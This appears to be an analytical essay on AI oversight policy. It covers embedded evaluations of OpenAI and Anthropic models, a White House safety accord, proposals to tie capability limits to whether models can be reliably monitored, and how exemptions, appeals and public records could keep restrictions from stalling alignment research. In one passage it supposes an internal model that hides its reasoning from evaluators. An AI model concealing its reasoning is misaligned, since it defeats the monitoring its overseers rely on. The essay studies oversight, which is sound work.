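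OpenAI's agreements are more limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. During the pilot, which is planned to run for six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

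Critics think these terms give OpenAI too much control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company can often approve the evaluators and choose which staff they speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not already approved.

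The choice of evaluators can create a conflict of interest even if they are allowed to criticise. Mowshowitz noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

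More access would not help much without enough people and time to use it. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. An embedded team of six can stay longer but still cannot read everything that thousands of agents do.

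How much other alignment researchers benefit depends on what the evaluators can publish. If Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's internal-only models hides its reasoning, the board committee will receive the full findings, but researchers elsewhere will not. None of the four OpenAI assessments is designed to examine which alignment experiments the company has delayed or rejected.

### The White House accord and proposed common standards

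On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz, the companies promised to set up internal controls, create teams to run them, work with independent auditors and form an independent committee to oversee those teams.

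Auditors might expose weak monitors and create work for alignment researchers. But the commitments reported so far do not give those researchers access to models or a way to challenge restrictions on their work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards its commitments under the accord. Some of the access its auditors get is therefore access that critics find inadequate.

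By early December, the companies had done only some of what they had promised. CNA's report on a 3 December meeting, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, gives the accord's deadlines.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI says it has introduced them; Transluce will see some of the documents |
| Keeping chains of thought from automated graders | Part of guidelines that OpenAI said in September it was putting into practice |
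| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR had started by 15 October; the others had more limited access |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Agreements with four organisations; access short of an employee's |
| Accord: internal team and outside auditor | Due by 31 December |
| Accord: minimum internal standards and a board committee meeting | Due by 31 January 2027 |

Companies are also discussing shared rules. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a safety standards body by early 2027. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability level. It said the first such test should focus on whether people can reliably monitor the model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

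Under this proposal, capability research would sometimes have to wait for monitoring research, which is close to what many advocates of restriction want. But developers would also be allowed to build something more powerful once they had a good monitoring result. If researchers wrongly concluded that their monitors worked, a dangerous system could be built sooner. Researchers would need to publish their methods, or at least show them to independent critics, before a developer relied on them.

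The measure of capability is also open to dispute. OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

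### Exemptions and the problem of false labels

Exempting protective research can reduce the cost of a restriction without lifting it. The clearest precedent is the American pause on gain-of-function research, during which officials allowed 10 of 21 affected projects to continue. More recently, during OpenAI's September pause, the company's agents kept testing its security while other work on its most capable models stopped. In both cases, someone had to decide that the exempted work should go ahead.

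The larger difficulty is that developers may label capability work as safety research to qualify for an exemption. Suppose a field has 100 alignment projects and 1,000 capability projects, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of genuine applications and 20 per cent of disguised ones. If all the alignment projects and 5 per cent of the capability projects apply, the reviewers will exempt 90 alignment projects and 10 capability projects. If 30 per cent of the capability projects apply, the reviewers will exempt 60 of them, making up two-fifths of all exempt projects, even though the reviewers' error rates have not changed. A valuable exemption attracts more false applications than a minor one, so it needs more careful review.

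Some methods, such as those that reduce hallucinations, improve both safety and capability, so many applications to do such work as safety research would not be plainly dishonest. Reviewers could therefore ask applicants to show an improvement in safety while holding the model's capability roughly constant. That would exclude some good research with large spillovers into capability, so reviewers might allow such work under tighter limits on what happens to the results.

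For example, a developer could be allowed to train a model for an exempt experiment but not to release it or use its output to train other models. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models. Records kept for this purpose could help enforce the rule by showing whether a model trained under an exemption had ended up in a product. They would not stop researchers from remembering what they had learned and using it elsewhere.

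Checks deter false labels only if developers face consequences when caught. Suppose a developer gains 4 months from a disguised project if nobody notices, and loses 12 months of exemptions if an auditor does. On average, the developer gains by cheating unless auditors catch at least a quarter of such projects. A larger penalty would deter more cheating with fewer audits, but it might also frighten honest researchers whose work falls near the boundary.

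### Priority, expiry and appeals

When systems reopen after a pause, the order in which work restarts affects how long safety research is delayed. In August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. The benefit of this can be large if safety work is a small share of the total. Suppose a company restarts 20 experiments, one a day, and 5 of them are for safety. In a random order, the average experiment restarts on day 10.5. If the safety experiments go first, they restart on day 3 on average, 7.5 days sooner, and the others restart on day 13 on average, 2.5 days later. But priority gives people another reason to falsely label their work as safety research, and an experiment that is safe to run elsewhere may not need priority.

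If a restriction has an expiry date, officials have to justify keeping it, and researchers don't have to justify lifting it. American secrecy orders on inventions already have expiry dates. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an order normally lasts no more than a year, but officials can renew it if they decide that the national interest still requires secrecy. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years, far more than the government issues in a year, so officials must be renewing most of them. An expiry date alone therefore does little if officials can easily renew the restriction. The flu researchers' voluntary pause in 2012 also overran. It was planned for 60 days but lasted about ten months longer.

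The end date for a restriction on an alignment finding could depend on how soon others are likely to make the same discovery. If they would probably take four months, a one-year restriction would give little protection in its last eight months but would still keep the finding from alignment researchers. MIRI's draft treaty sets a shorter limit of thirty days for emergency changes to its research rules.

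Appeals help when the original decision-maker has misunderstood the work or has an interest in stopping it. An inventor under a US secrecy order can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation for losses. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, or straight to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the same organisation. This route covers only Transluce's own assessment, so an employee whose alignment experiment a manager has rejected can't use it.

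Appeals also correct only mistaken refusals, because a researcher whose experiment is refused has a reason to complain, while someone whom a dangerous experiment might harm will usually not know about it. A fair procedure would let safety staff challenge approvals as well as refusals. It would also need a deadline, since an appeal that takes six months can do as much damage as the original decision.

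### Records of what a restriction stopped

Published records would let outsiders judge whether a restriction was too broad, and would help in deciding on the next one. The US government's secrecy orders on inventions are again a modest precedent. The Federation of American Scientists has obtained and published yearly totals, so the public can see how many orders exist without learning what the inventions are.

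AI evaluators are starting to disclose more about the limits on their work. Transluce plans to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research called its right to explain such limits an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. METR has already published reviews that disclose such limits. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* stated that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

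Those disclosures cover evaluators but not the alignment researchers who work for a developer. A company could publish a similar record of the experiments it stopped, with the reason for each decision and the date of its next review. It could withhold technical details and let an embedded evaluator check the full version. Stating the reason would make it harder to present a commercial decision as a safety measure. Even a complete record would leave out experiments that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal, so the company would need to ask its staff about those separately.
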